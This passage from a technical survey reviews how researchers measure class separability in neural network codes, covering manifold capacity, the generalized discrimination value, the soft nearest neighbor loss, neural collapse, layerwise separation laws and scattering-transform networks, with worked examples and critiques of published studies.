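A radius of 1 and a dimension of 8 give a capacity of 0.25, the first value in the ten-class example. An encoder can double this by halving the dimension to 4 or by shrinking the radius to about 0.58. For large radii, capacity approaches 1/D, close to the value for unbounded surfaces. For small radii, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, so capacity depends mainly on R²D. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the same trade-off, with capacity staying constant as long as R√D does. The approximation fails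 for very small radii because it grows without limit as the radius shrinks.

The early theory assumed that classes lie in random positions relative to one another, but in real codes their positions are correlated. If the centers of the cat and dog classes lie close together, it is easier to separate animals from vehicles but harder to separate classes under a random labeling that puts cats and dogs on opposite sides. Correlated centers therefore lower capacity for random labels.

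Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, developed GLUE, a framework that works directly on a given set of classes, including their correlations. To compute N_crit, GLUE randomly labels each class +1 or −1 and draws a random vector t with normally distributed coordinates. It flips the sign of every code in the classes labeled −1, then forms the cone of all sums of the resulting codes, weighted by non-negative numbers. N_crit is the average squared length of t's projection onto this cone.

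The squared length works as a count of dimensions because projecting t onto a linear subspace gives, on average, a squared length equal to the subspace's dimension. Suppose ten classes have shrunk to ten perpendicular points. The projection keeps only the positive components of t along ten directions, and each contributes ½ on average. N_crit is then 5 and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's theorem. The calculation needs no trained probe, so there is no learning rate or stopping rule to choose.

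Later GLUE papers add a factor called utility, Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1:

capacity = Ψ(1 + 1/R²) / D

As classes shrink to points, 1/R² grows without limit but capacity does not, so the utility Ψ falls toward 0. Low utility means an encoder has compressed its classes further than separating them requires.

### Capacity across the layers of image networks

Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For AlexNet they used five sets of 50 classes and, in one version, only the highest-scoring 10% of each class's images. Capacity at the pixels was no better than for random points, but it was about ten times higher in the last layers. The class manifolds' dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8.

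With these figures, the approximation gives a rise in capacity from about 0.02 to 0.13. The drop in dimension alone would increase capacity fourfold, while the drop in radius alone would less than double it. Cohen and colleagues tested this by replacing the classes with balls that had the observed dimensions but kept the radius measured at the pixels. The balls reached 90% of the actual capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The drop in dimension was therefore the main cause of the rise, though the smaller radius also contributed a good deal in the last layers.

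The network's operations reliably reduced the manifolds' radius, their dimension and the correlation between their centers only in combination and with trained weights. ReLU steps usually reduced the radius and the correlation but raised the dimension. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, lowered the radius and dimension but usually raised the correlation.

An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement over the pixels, and shuffling images between classes removed the trained network's improvement. The vision transformer in the previous section, however, made more than half of the classes separable even with random weights. The networks and images differ, so the comparison is loose, but the results fit the idea that width can make classes separable without making them easy to separate in a few dimensions.

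Absolute capacity values depend on sampling, because a class with more images is harder to separate. Cohen and colleagues therefore emphasized capacity relative to shuffled classes. They found that this relative capacity varied little with the number of classes beyond about 50.

### Capacity during training

A network can reach high accuracy through either "lazy" or "rich" training. Lazy training barely changes the encoder and mostly fits the final classifier, while in rich training the encoder learns features for the task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues varied a scale factor that controls how rich the training is. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured capacity on test images in the last layer. Test accuracy rose in both kinds of training, but capacity rose more when training was richer. For a simplified two-layer network, they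 also proved that after one training step capacity increases with the learning rate, and accuracy increases with capacity.

Manifolds with equal capacity can differ in geometry. In networks trained on simulated decision-making tasks, final capacity was about the same whether the initial connections had high or low rank. But the networks that started with low-rank connections ended with larger manifold radii and smaller manifold dimensions than those that started with high-rank connections.

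*Two Speeds of Learning* used N_crit to study "grokking", in which a network fits its training data perfectly long before its test accuracy improves. The paper found that the encoder was already improving during this delay, while the final classifier remained fitted to the training examples. This contradicts one explanation of grokking, that the encoder stays almost unchanged until test accuracy starts to improve. Chou and colleagues trained simple feedforward networks and, where possible, transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five items, and finding the parity of three hidden inputs among 40. Between 20% and 80% of the total fall in N_crit on training data, and between 5% and 50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise.

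Capacity measurements also showed that an earlier example of grokking was misleading. Researchers had produced it on handwritten digits by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. N_crit rose and probe accuracy fell before test accuracy improved, so training at first made the codes worse. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, against nearly 98% for a standard support vector machine. With ordinary initial weights and the full data set, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

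Chou and colleagues computed these values of N_crit from 30 sampled codes per class. They chose 30 to ensure that the classes were separable at full width, because N_crit is undefined otherwise. The values therefore describe the sample and not necessarily the whole class.

### Prompting and reasoning in language models

Measuring capacity can distinguish the quality of a code from the quality of the model's own readout. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) asked language models to sort sentences into five emotion categories. The prompts contained either an instruction or worked examples, called demonstrations. Another language model wrote the sentences, each of which also had a topic and an intent.

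With five demonstrations or fewer, accuracy was lower than with an instruction, but capacity at the last token (the final piece of text the model reads before answering) was higher. Accuracy with five demonstrations ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the prompt contained, while capacity in the final layer barely changed. Even the worst runs had a higher capacity than runs with the instruction. When the category names in the demonstrations were consistently swapped, accuracy fell sharply and capacity again stayed about the same. In all these cases the emotions were separable in the codes, and the errors arose mostly in turning the codes into words.

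In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked capacity while a model reasoned step by step. In the main task, the model evaluated 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, which has about eight billion parameters, got 99% of the final answers right when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer at once. For each operation, Chun and colleagues grouped the model's codes by whether the correct result was true or false. With two classes, capacity is 2/N_crit. For 256 random points, Cover's theorem implies an N_crit of about 128 and a capacity of about 0.016.

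The capacity for a result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then quickly fell to near the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when a later operation used the result. By contrast, a linear probe's accuracy stayed above 90% through the next two operations. The second rise still appeared when the model had to write asterisks in place of the earlier results, so it was not simply preparation for copying them out. Chun and colleagues found similar pulses in two other models and in a task that required checking a person's age, income and other details against eligibility rules.

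They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use. The timing supports a link between capacity and computation. The claim about readiness is stronger, because the model's trained weights can pick out a particular direction just as a probe can, so they might still be able to use a result with low capacity. Testing this would require altering the codes and checking whether later steps fail.

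### Predicting failure on new classes

Higher capacity for the training classes does not always make a code more useful. Chou and colleagues trained probes, in their experiments on lazy and rich training, to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from the codes of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on these new classes first increased as training became richer, then dropped sharply in the richest setting. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not show this drop.

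Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether failures to generalize can be detected in advance. They trained five types of image network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the optimizer and the penalty on large weights. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached 88–95% on test images. Networks whose CIFAR-10 classes had higher dimension and utility tended to do better on new classes from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted performance on the new classes only weakly and inconsistently.

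A higher dimension lowers capacity, which makes the training classes harder to separate, but it also predicts better transfer, probably because an encoder that compresses its classes too far discards variation that other tasks need. This relationship holds only for trained networks of similar accuracy, since untrained networks also have a high dimension but generalize poorly. It also did not hold for blurred or noisy versions of the original images, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

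Chou and colleagues then tested a rule for choosing between two published sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer weights always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. They chose the set with the higher dimension and utility, and made no choice if the two measures disagreed. The published table lists choices for 14 pairs, although the text mentions 15. Across nine other image data sets, the choices were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, compared with a reported 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

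That contrast makes the geometric measures look better than they are. They ranked the older weights higher for 13 of the 14 pairs, and the older weights did better in most comparisons. By the table's figures, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of 126 comparisons, or 67%. All of the measures' advantage over that simple rule comes from one design, WideResNet-50. There they ranked the newer weights higher, which was correct on eight of the nine data sets. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments, which varied training settings within each design, are better evidence that dimension and utility predict transfer.

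## Distance scores: the generalized discrimination value and the soft nearest neighbor loss

Distance scores compare how far apart codes lie within a class and between classes. They take little compute because they need neither a trained probe nor the repeated projections used to estimate manifold capacity. But classes can have short internal distances without being linearly separable, and vice versa.

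### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the generalized discrimination value (GDV) to compare layers of different widths. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rescale each coordinate by subtracting its mean over all inputs, dividing by its standard deviation and halving the result.
2. For each class, average the distances between all pairs of its codes. The mean of these averages over all classes is d_within.
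3. For each pair of classes, average the distances between codes of one class and codes of the other. The mean over all pairs of classes is d_between.
4. Subtract, and divide by the square root of the number of coordinates D, because distances grow at about that rate as coordinates are added:

GDV = (d_within − d_between) / √D

A lower score is better. The score is about 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for two classes of equal size that have each collapsed to a point.

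In the code (a, b) for the two-pixel images, both coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so rescaling puts the four images at (±½, ±½). Two images with the spot on the same side are a distance of 1 apart. Images on different sides are 1 or √2 apart, or 1.21 on average. The GDV for left versus right is therefore (1 − 1.21)/√2 = −0.15. For the raw pixels it is +0.29, so the encoder improves the score. The code (a, b) also gets +0.29 if a × b determines the labels. There are three ways to split four images into two pairs, and their scores of −0.15, −0.15 and +0.29 average to exactly 0, as they should for shuffled labels.

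The code separates left from right perfectly but scores only −0.15, because brightness varies as much as position does and so keeps images on the same side apart. An encoder that output only a, and discarded brightness, would score −1. The GDV thus gives better scores to collapsed classes than to the flattened manifolds that DiCarlo and Cox preferred.

Irrelevant coordinates can hide a perfect separation almost completely. Suppose one coordinate splits two classes without error and 99 others contain only noise. A linear probe can ignore the noise, but the GDV is about −0.007. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, developed a training method that avoids this problem. For each coordinate, they computed the ratio of the variation between two classes to the variation within them, then trained the encoder to separate the classes only on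 the coordinates that already separated them best. They argue that two classes may be alike in some respects, so an encoder should not have to separate them on every coordinate.

The GDV's formula makes the score depend on the number and size of the classes, although Schilling and colleagues describe it as independent of both. With K classes of equal size, the lowest possible score is −√(K/(2(K − 1))), which is −1 for two classes and −0.75 for ten. If two classes each collapse to a single point and one is nine times as large as the other, the score is −1.67. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between data sets that differ in the number or relative sizes of their classes.

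### The GDV across layers

Schilling and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST), images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, and computed each layer's GDV on test images. The score began to fall at the first layer for digits, after about two layers for clothing and after about five for CIFAR-10. It dropped quickly over about five layers, to −0.4 for digits, −0.3 for clothing and −0.1 for CIFAR-10, then leveled off or fell more slowly. The best possible score was −0.75 because all three collections have ten classes.

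On CIFAR-10, the GDV followed the same curve from layer to layer in networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers, though the curve ended earlier in the shallower ones. Schilling, Maier and colleagues (2021) also report in *Quantifying the separability of data classes in neural networks* that each layer's final GDV was highly reproducible across different starting weights. The GDV also fell in a deep belief network, a stack of layers trained one at a time, without labels, to model the digits. It decreased for about 30 layers and then slowly rose.

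Schilling and colleagues interpret the flat or rising start of the curve as a preparatory phase, in which the network recombines classes before separating them. Results for ResNet-50 are a reason to treat this interpretation with caution. The same group computed the network's GDV on Caltech-101 photographs and found no rapid fall until the second-to-last layer, but Alain and Bengio's linear probes of ResNet-50 improved at almost every step. The comparison is not exact because the two studies used different images, but a flat GDV does not prove that linear separability has stopped improving.

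*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) found a similar mismatch in BERT, an early language model. Liu and Wu gave the model 800 sentences of four grammatical types, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". Linear probes could identify the type from the codes of the main words after the second layer, but the types clustered most clearly in the middle layers. The "way" sentences stood out most, which Liu and Wu attribute to their distinct grammar. But they all contain the word "way", and that word alone could have set them apart.

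The GDV's advantage over linear probes is that it has no training settings to choose. Schilling and colleagues call it "non-invasive", arguing that measuring accuracy at a hidden layer requires adding and training a classifier, which alters the network. This objection does not apply to linear probes, which leave the encoder fixed.

*Hidden Classification Layers* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2023) used the GDV to check whether a training method worked as intended. The method attached a linear classifier to each hidden layer and added its errors to the training loss, so that training would make the classes easier to separate at every layer. Test accuracy rose in all 13 combinations of network and data set. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 66.2% to 71.5% for LeNet-5, a small early network, and from 86.3% to 89.0% for ResNet-18. When the training set also included shifted and mirrored images, the method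 raised ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The GDV improved in almost all cases, which supports the view that the added classifiers changed the hidden codes. With or without these classifiers, though, the GDV fell only slightly or fluctuated in the early layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. The accuracy gains are harder to assess because Apicella and colleagues report no variation between runs. They also searched for the best weights for the added classifiers, so the modified networks had more settings to tune.

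### The soft nearest neighbor loss

The GDV gives every pair of codes equal weight, however far apart they are. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) studies a score that can concentrate on nearby codes. Frosst et al. call it a measure of "entanglement", so lower values mean better separation.

Imagine drawing a random neighbor for each code xᵢ from the other codes in a batch, with nearer codes more likely. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbor belongs to the same class. For a batch of n codes with labels yᵢ, it is

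loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

The numerator sums over every other code j with the same label as i, and the denominator sums over every other code k.

The temperature T sets how quickly a code's influence fades with distance. Suppose a code has one neighbor of its own class at distance 1 and one of another class at distance 2. The probability of drawing the neighbor of its own class is 1/(1 + exp(−3/T)), or 95% at T = 1 but only 57% at T = 10. At very high temperatures all codes become equally likely, and with ten classes of equal size the loss approaches log 10, or about 2.3. To avoid choosing a temperature by hand, Frosst and colleagues usually search for the T that minimizes the loss.

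Frosst and colleagues tracked this loss in the last block of a ResNet as it learned CIFAR-10. Entanglement between classes fell in every layer at first, then rose again in all layers except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. They infer that the earlier layers were learning features that several classes share. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, entanglement fell during training, perhaps because digits are already easier to separate in the raw pixels.

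### When mixing classes helps

Separating classes more in the hidden layers does not always make a better classifier. Frosst and colleagues rewarded high entanglement in those layers, which pushes classes together, while still training the output to classify correctly. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST, over four runs each. On CIFAR-10, the average over 100 runs rose from 89.71% to 89.90%.

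These gains are small, and the networks used no other method to prevent overfitting. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. A separate search over 64 training runs on CIFAR-10 allowed a reward for either mixing or separation, and it converged on a strong reward for mixing. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the network trained to mix classes overfit less severely than the ordinary one and began to overfit about 5,000 steps later.

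Frosst and colleagues suggest that mixing classes leads the network to group inputs by other features, such as shapes that occur in several classes. An encoder that gathers each class into a tight cluster may behave unpredictably when a new image falls outside all the clusters. The networks trained to mix classes also made it easier to detect unfamiliar inputs, which had fewer neighbors from the predicted class than normal inputs did.

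Agarap (2021), in *Text Classification and Clustering with Annealing Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, tried to reproduce the benefit on text, with mixed results. The networks were trained to sort news articles into four topics. Rewarding mixing raised average accuracy slightly in one of four setups, from 89.34% to 89.60%. In the other three, accuracy fell from 87% to 82%, 50% and 25% (chance level). Rewarding separation instead gave small gains in all four. Agarap suspects that the networks were too shallow for mixing to help. Another possible cause is the reward's fixed, untuned weight of 100, which may have overwhelmed the classification loss.

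The benefit of mixing is compatible with the results of Apicella and colleagues, who improved accuracy by making hidden layers more linearly separable. Frosst and colleagues rewarded a different property, short distances between codes of different classes. One code can have both properties, as in the earlier example where one coordinate separates the classes and the other 99 do not depend on the class. Both methods also constrain what the hidden layers can learn, which may reduce overfitting. A low GDV or a low soft nearest neighbor loss in a hidden layer is therefore not evidence by itself that the encoder is better.

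### Strips and split classes

Several older scores also compare distances or spreads. For a single coordinate, the Fisher ratio of two classes is the squared difference between their means divided by the sum of their variances. With more coordinates, it can be computed along the direction that makes it largest. The ratio can be low even when the means differ, if the variances are large. *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 paper on how language models represent numbers, describes a network whose number codes had clear patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes still could not identify remainders better than chance, because the variation within each class was too large relative to the pattern.

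The silhouette score of a point is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its class and b is its average distance to the nearest other class. The score of a data set is the mean over all points. For each pair of classes, the Davies–Bouldin index adds the average distance of each class's points from their center and divides the sum by the distance between the two centers. It then takes the largest ratio for each class and averages over classes. Lower values mean better separation. Guan, Loew and Ko (2020), in *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers*, proposed the distance-based separability index (DSI), which compares whole distributions of distances instead of averages. For each class, it takes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of within-class and between-class distances, then averages over classes.

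Two examples show where these scores depart from linear separability:

- **Parallel strips.** Two classes evenly fill two parallel line segments, each 10 units long and 1 unit apart, tilted at 45° to the axes. A line halfway between them separates the classes perfectly.
- **A split class.** On a single coordinate, half of class A lies at −10 and half at 0, while an equally large class B lies at 1. A threshold at ½ separates them perfectly. Handwritten 2s could form a split class of this kind, since some people write them with a loop and others without.

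| Score | What it rewards | Best value | Strips | Split class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDV | Shorter distances within classes than between them, after rescaling | −1 | −0.04 | −0.38 |
| Silhouette | Points closer to their own class than to the nearest other class | 1 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Davies–Bouldin | Classes that are compact relative to the distance between their centers | 0 | 5 | 0.83 |
| DSI | Different distributions of distances within and between classes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
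| Fisher ratio, best direction | Distant means and little spread along one direction | No limit | Infinite | 1.44 |

The strips score badly on every measure except the Fisher ratio, because most points in a strip are farther from one another than from the nearest part of the other strip. The Fisher ratio compares the classes along the direction straight across the strips, where neither class has any spread. The split class scores worse on all five measures than it would if all of class A lay at 0, which would put every score at its best value. But the far half of the class doesn't make it harder to classify.

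The tilt of the strips affects only the GDV. If they lie parallel to an axis, rescaling shrinks their length relative to the gap, and the score improves from −0.04 to −0.44. Schilling and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial data sets. The average GDV was −0.115 before the maps, and individual scores changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction.

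Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann (2023) observe in *DCSI* that the silhouette score and similar indices favor round clusters. Their index compares the gap between classes with the largest gap inside a class, ignoring isolated points. It would give the strips 0.91 out of 1 if neighboring points were 0.1 apart, but the split class 0.09. The low score is deliberate because the index is meant to measure whether each class forms one connected cluster, not whether a classifier can separate the classes.

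At a low temperature, the soft nearest neighbor loss is close to 0 for the split class, and also for the strips if the points within each strip are close together. Frosst and colleagues showed that minimizing the loss leaves a class in two clusters if it started in two. But the loss can also be near 0 for classes that no hyperplane separates, such as the clusters of noisy two-pixel images labeled by a × b, because nearly every point's close neighbors share its class.

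### What current evaluations report

Researchers still use distance scores to choose layers. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) used the silhouette score and the distances between class means to choose the 32nd layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) paired the GDV with a linear classifier, which guards against the failures above.

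*Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentVerse, a toolkit that reports four scores for how well codes form groups: the silhouette score, the Davies–Bouldin index, normalized mutual information (NMI) and "cluster learnability". The GDV is not among them. NMI measures how well automatically discovered clusters match the class labels, from 0 to 1. Cluster learnability is the accuracy of a linear probe on held-out data, averaged over classes.

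Alafrange and colleagues tested the toolkit on simulated codes with five classes. For clearly separated clusters, the silhouette score was 0.89 and both NMI and cluster learnability were 1. For codes without class structure, the silhouette score was 0.01, NMI was 0.001 and cluster learnability was 0.23 (chance is 0.20). The scores agree in these simple cases but would disagree on the strips, where the probe would be perfect and the silhouette score would be 0.08.

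Whether the silhouette score describes classes or discovered clusters can also change the conclusion. One of the three researchers who tried LatentVerse could not tell which its plot showed, and the developers have since added labels. In Agarap's news experiments, clusters discovered in the codes of an ordinary autoencoder had an average silhouette score of 0.68, slightly better than the 0.67 for clusters from an autoencoder also trained with the topic labels to separate classes. But the first set matched the four topics with only 30% accuracy, compared with 86% for the second.

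## Neural collapse and a texture network built to separate classes

Image classifiers trained for long enough tend to end up with compact, evenly spaced classes, the arrangement that does best on any distance score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It is unrelated to "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models that train on their own output.

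### After the last training error

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Each network made 300 or 350 passes through its training images, and well before the end it usually classified practically all of them correctly. Training does not stop there, because the loss also falls when a network becomes more confident in a correct answer. As it continued, the codes that feed the final linear classifier moved toward a simple arrangement:

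1. The codes of each class gather at the class mean.
2. The class means spread out evenly. Seen from their common center, they are all equally far away, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest possible for all pairs at once. With C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the direction of that class's mean.
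4. The classifier simply picks the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the classifier is optimal for the codes it receives.

A fully collapsed code meets Huang's definition because a hyperplane can separate any one of the evenly spaced class means from the others, but the code is not bijective. The even spacing also removes information about how the classes relate, since cats end up as far from dogs as from trucks.

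### The within-class variance ratio

Real networks only approach this limit, so researchers measure how close they get. The simplest measure, often labeled NC1 after the first property, is

ratio = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the codes around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their center, and Tr sums the variances of the coordinates. The ratio is therefore the average squared distance of a code from its class mean, divided by the average squared distance of a class mean from the center. It is 0 when the collapse is complete.

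In the example of needles, circles and pancakes from the section on manifold capacity, the class means lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so the variance of the means is 2² = 4. The circles have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so their within-class variance is 1² + 1² = 2, and the ratio of within-class variance to variance of the means is 2/4 = 0.5.

| Shape of the classes | Vertical spread | Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | Accuracy of the best boundary |
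|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 97.7% |
| Circles | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 97.7% |
| Pancakes | 10 | 25.25 | 0.125 | 97.7% |

The fourth column gives the formula that Papyan and colleagues used. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of division that skips directions in which the class means do not differ. The formula ignores the vertical spread, as the best boundary does. But it can also be 0 without any collapse. In the code (a, b) for the two-pixel images, light and dark spots on the same side stay 2 units apart. The simple ratio for left versus right is 1, but Papyan's formula gives 0, because images within each class vary only in brightness and the class means differ only in position.

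### Training images and new images

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images. They also compared each network's test accuracy when it stopped making training errors with its test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and data set, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. But it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. The learning rate dropped tenfold twice during training, which may account for some of the gains.

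Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements on training and test images. The training codes usually collapsed, but the test codes did not. They argue that it is unrealistic to expect test codes to collapse fully onto the correct means, because a network trained on ten images could then classify new ones as well as possible. Adding training images made the test codes more compact and the training codes less compact.

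Collapse is also neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy on new images. Hui and colleagues point out that a network can collapse its training set perfectly and still give random answers on other images, while a network trained for less than one pass through a huge data set can do well without collapse. In some of their experiments, the codes of more collapsed networks worked worse for a second task. They conclude that neural collapse mostly describes how a network fits its training data.

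### How much each layer contributes

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured the same kind of ratio at every layer. Their "separation fuzziness" D is Papyan's formula without the division by C. In trained image classifiers, they found that each layer multiplied it by roughly the same factor ρ:

D after l layers ≈ ρˡ × D at the pixels

In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness. The fuzziness halved every 3.45 layers, and about 2% was left after 19 layers. This decay is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Across nine combinations of network depth and training method, the correlation between layer number and log D was between −0.997 and −1.000.

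The pattern holds only under certain conditions. He and Su computed D on training images, and in the 20-layer network the line began to appear after about 100 passes through the data, once the later layers had caught up with the earlier ones. In residual networks, the steps were equal only when He and Su counted each block of layers as one step. The pattern did not appear without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's outputs during training, and it did not seem to hold for the language model BERT. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in newer language models, where each layer improves the prediction of the next token by about the same factor. This does not show that language models separate classes at a steady rate.

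He and Su suggest that equal steps are a sign of a good network. They compared two networks with about the same training loss. The one with equal steps reached 23.9% test accuracy, and the other, which was trained with some weights frozen, reached 19.7%. This is weak evidence, because freezing weights may harm a network in other ways. He and Su also say that some networks with good test performance do not follow the law.

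Later tests suggest that the equal steps depend on the training settings. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, state that just as many networks break the law as obey it. They trained networks on handwritten digits and measured separation by the logarithm of the simple variance ratio. With strongly nonlinear units, most of the separation happened in the last layers. Training noise from wrong labels, dropout, small batches or a high learning rate shifted separation toward earlier layers, and with a lot of noise most of it happened in the first layers. Test accuracy was highest when the two effects balanced and the steps were equal. Adding noise to an image network trained on CIFAR-10 also evened out the steps and raised accuracy. However, dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting, so the equal steps may accompany the improvement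 without causing it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, proved a similar law for networks made only of linear layers. This is compatible with the result that linear encoders cannot disentangle classes, because they assume that the data are linearly separable from the start and use the simple variance ratio, which a linear layer can lower by shrinking directions in which points vary mostly within classes.

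In their experiments on CIFAR-10, one network had eight ReLU layers and another had three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both, linear probes classified nearly all the training images correctly after the first few layers, and the remaining layers compressed the classes further. The variance ratio may therefore fall late in a network because the layers are tightening classes that were already linearly separable.

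### Classes as random processes

In all these studies, researchers trained a network and then measured what it had learned. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) instead take neural collapse as a design goal and choose the weights in advance. They call a network with preset weights a data disentangler if, under a suitable model of the data, it maps each input to a code that separates the classes. Huang's constructions also use chosen weights, but they depend on a finite list of labeled points, whereas a data disentangler has to identify the class from the properties of a single input.

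Rows of 10,000 pixels, each light (+1) or dark (−1), show how this is possible. In the "speckled" class, every pixel is a fair coin toss. In the "blotchy" class, each pixel has a 75% chance of matching the one before it. No hyperplane in pixel space separates the classes, because a row and its negative are equally likely in each class. Left and right in the two-pixel images present the same obstacle. But about 50% of neighboring pairs differ in a speckled row and about 25% in a blotchy one, and a single row is usually within one percentage point of these figures. An encoder that outputs the share of differing pairs separates the classes almost without error.

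Zhang and colleagues generalize this idea. They treat a class as a set of random processes and assume that each image arises in two steps: a draw selects a process X from the set, and X then generates the image x. Each process has statistics s(X), such as the expected share of differing neighbors. The model makes two assumptions about them:

- The statistics of processes from different classes do not overlap.
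- A single image is enough to estimate them, so the network can compute an estimate ŝ(x) that is close to s(X).

The second assumption is that processes are ergodic, meaning that an average over many positions in one large image matches the average over many images. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a whole image is light (+1) or dark (−1). This process is not ergodic, because its average brightness is 0 over many images but +1 or −1 within any one image. Zhang and colleagues handle such cases by treating the process as a mixture of ergodic ones, here an all-light and an all-dark process. A theorem guarantees that this is possible for any stationary process, meaning one whose statistics are the same at every position.

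Textures such as gravel or woven cloth suit this model because they repeat similar structures many times within one image. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that neural encoders in general work by estimating statistics of this kind, but their experiments do not test this. It is also less clear how the idea would apply to a photograph of a face, where a structure such as the nose appears only once, leaving no repeats to average over.

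### The scattering transform

To choose statistics for textures, Zhang and colleagues use the wavelet scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. A wavelet is a small ripple with a particular size and orientation whose values sum to zero. The transform works as follows:

1. Slide each wavelet over the image and record how strongly it matches at every position.
2. Take the absolute value of each response. This keeps the strength of the ripple and discards its exact alignment.
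3. Average the result over a large area to get one coordinate of the code.
4. Apply coarser wavelets to the maps from step 2, then take absolute values and averages again.

For two wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂ and an averaging filter φ, the resulting coordinate is

S(x) = | |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ

where ⋆ stands for sliding a filter over an image.

In the rows of pixels, the simplest wavelet takes half the difference between two neighbors, which is 0 if they match and +1 or −1 if they differ. The average of these responses is nearly 0 in both classes because the positive and negative values cancel. The average of their absolute values is the share of neighboring pairs that differ, which separates the classes. The second round of wavelets captures how the responses are arranged. If two rows have the same share of differing pairs, but the pairs are evenly spread in one row and bunched together in the other,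 only the bunched row would produce a strong response to a much coarser wavelet.

To check what the statistics preserve, Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its scattering statistics matched those of a real texture. The resulting images resembled the originals, though the researchers judged this by eye.

### Fine-tuning near the starting weights

Real textures do not fit the model exactly, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the scattering transform as a convolutional network that can be trained further. The network has four to six blocks, and its starting weights compute the transform exactly. Training can change the wavelet filters and let the network combine channels (the maps that different filters produce), which the original transform never does.

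Training has two phases. The first trains only a linear classifier on top of the fixed transform. The second trains everything, with a penalty of λ times the distance the filter weights have moved from their starting values. Zhang and colleagues tried λ = 0, 0.1 and 1. With λ = 0, only the low learning rate discourages large movements.

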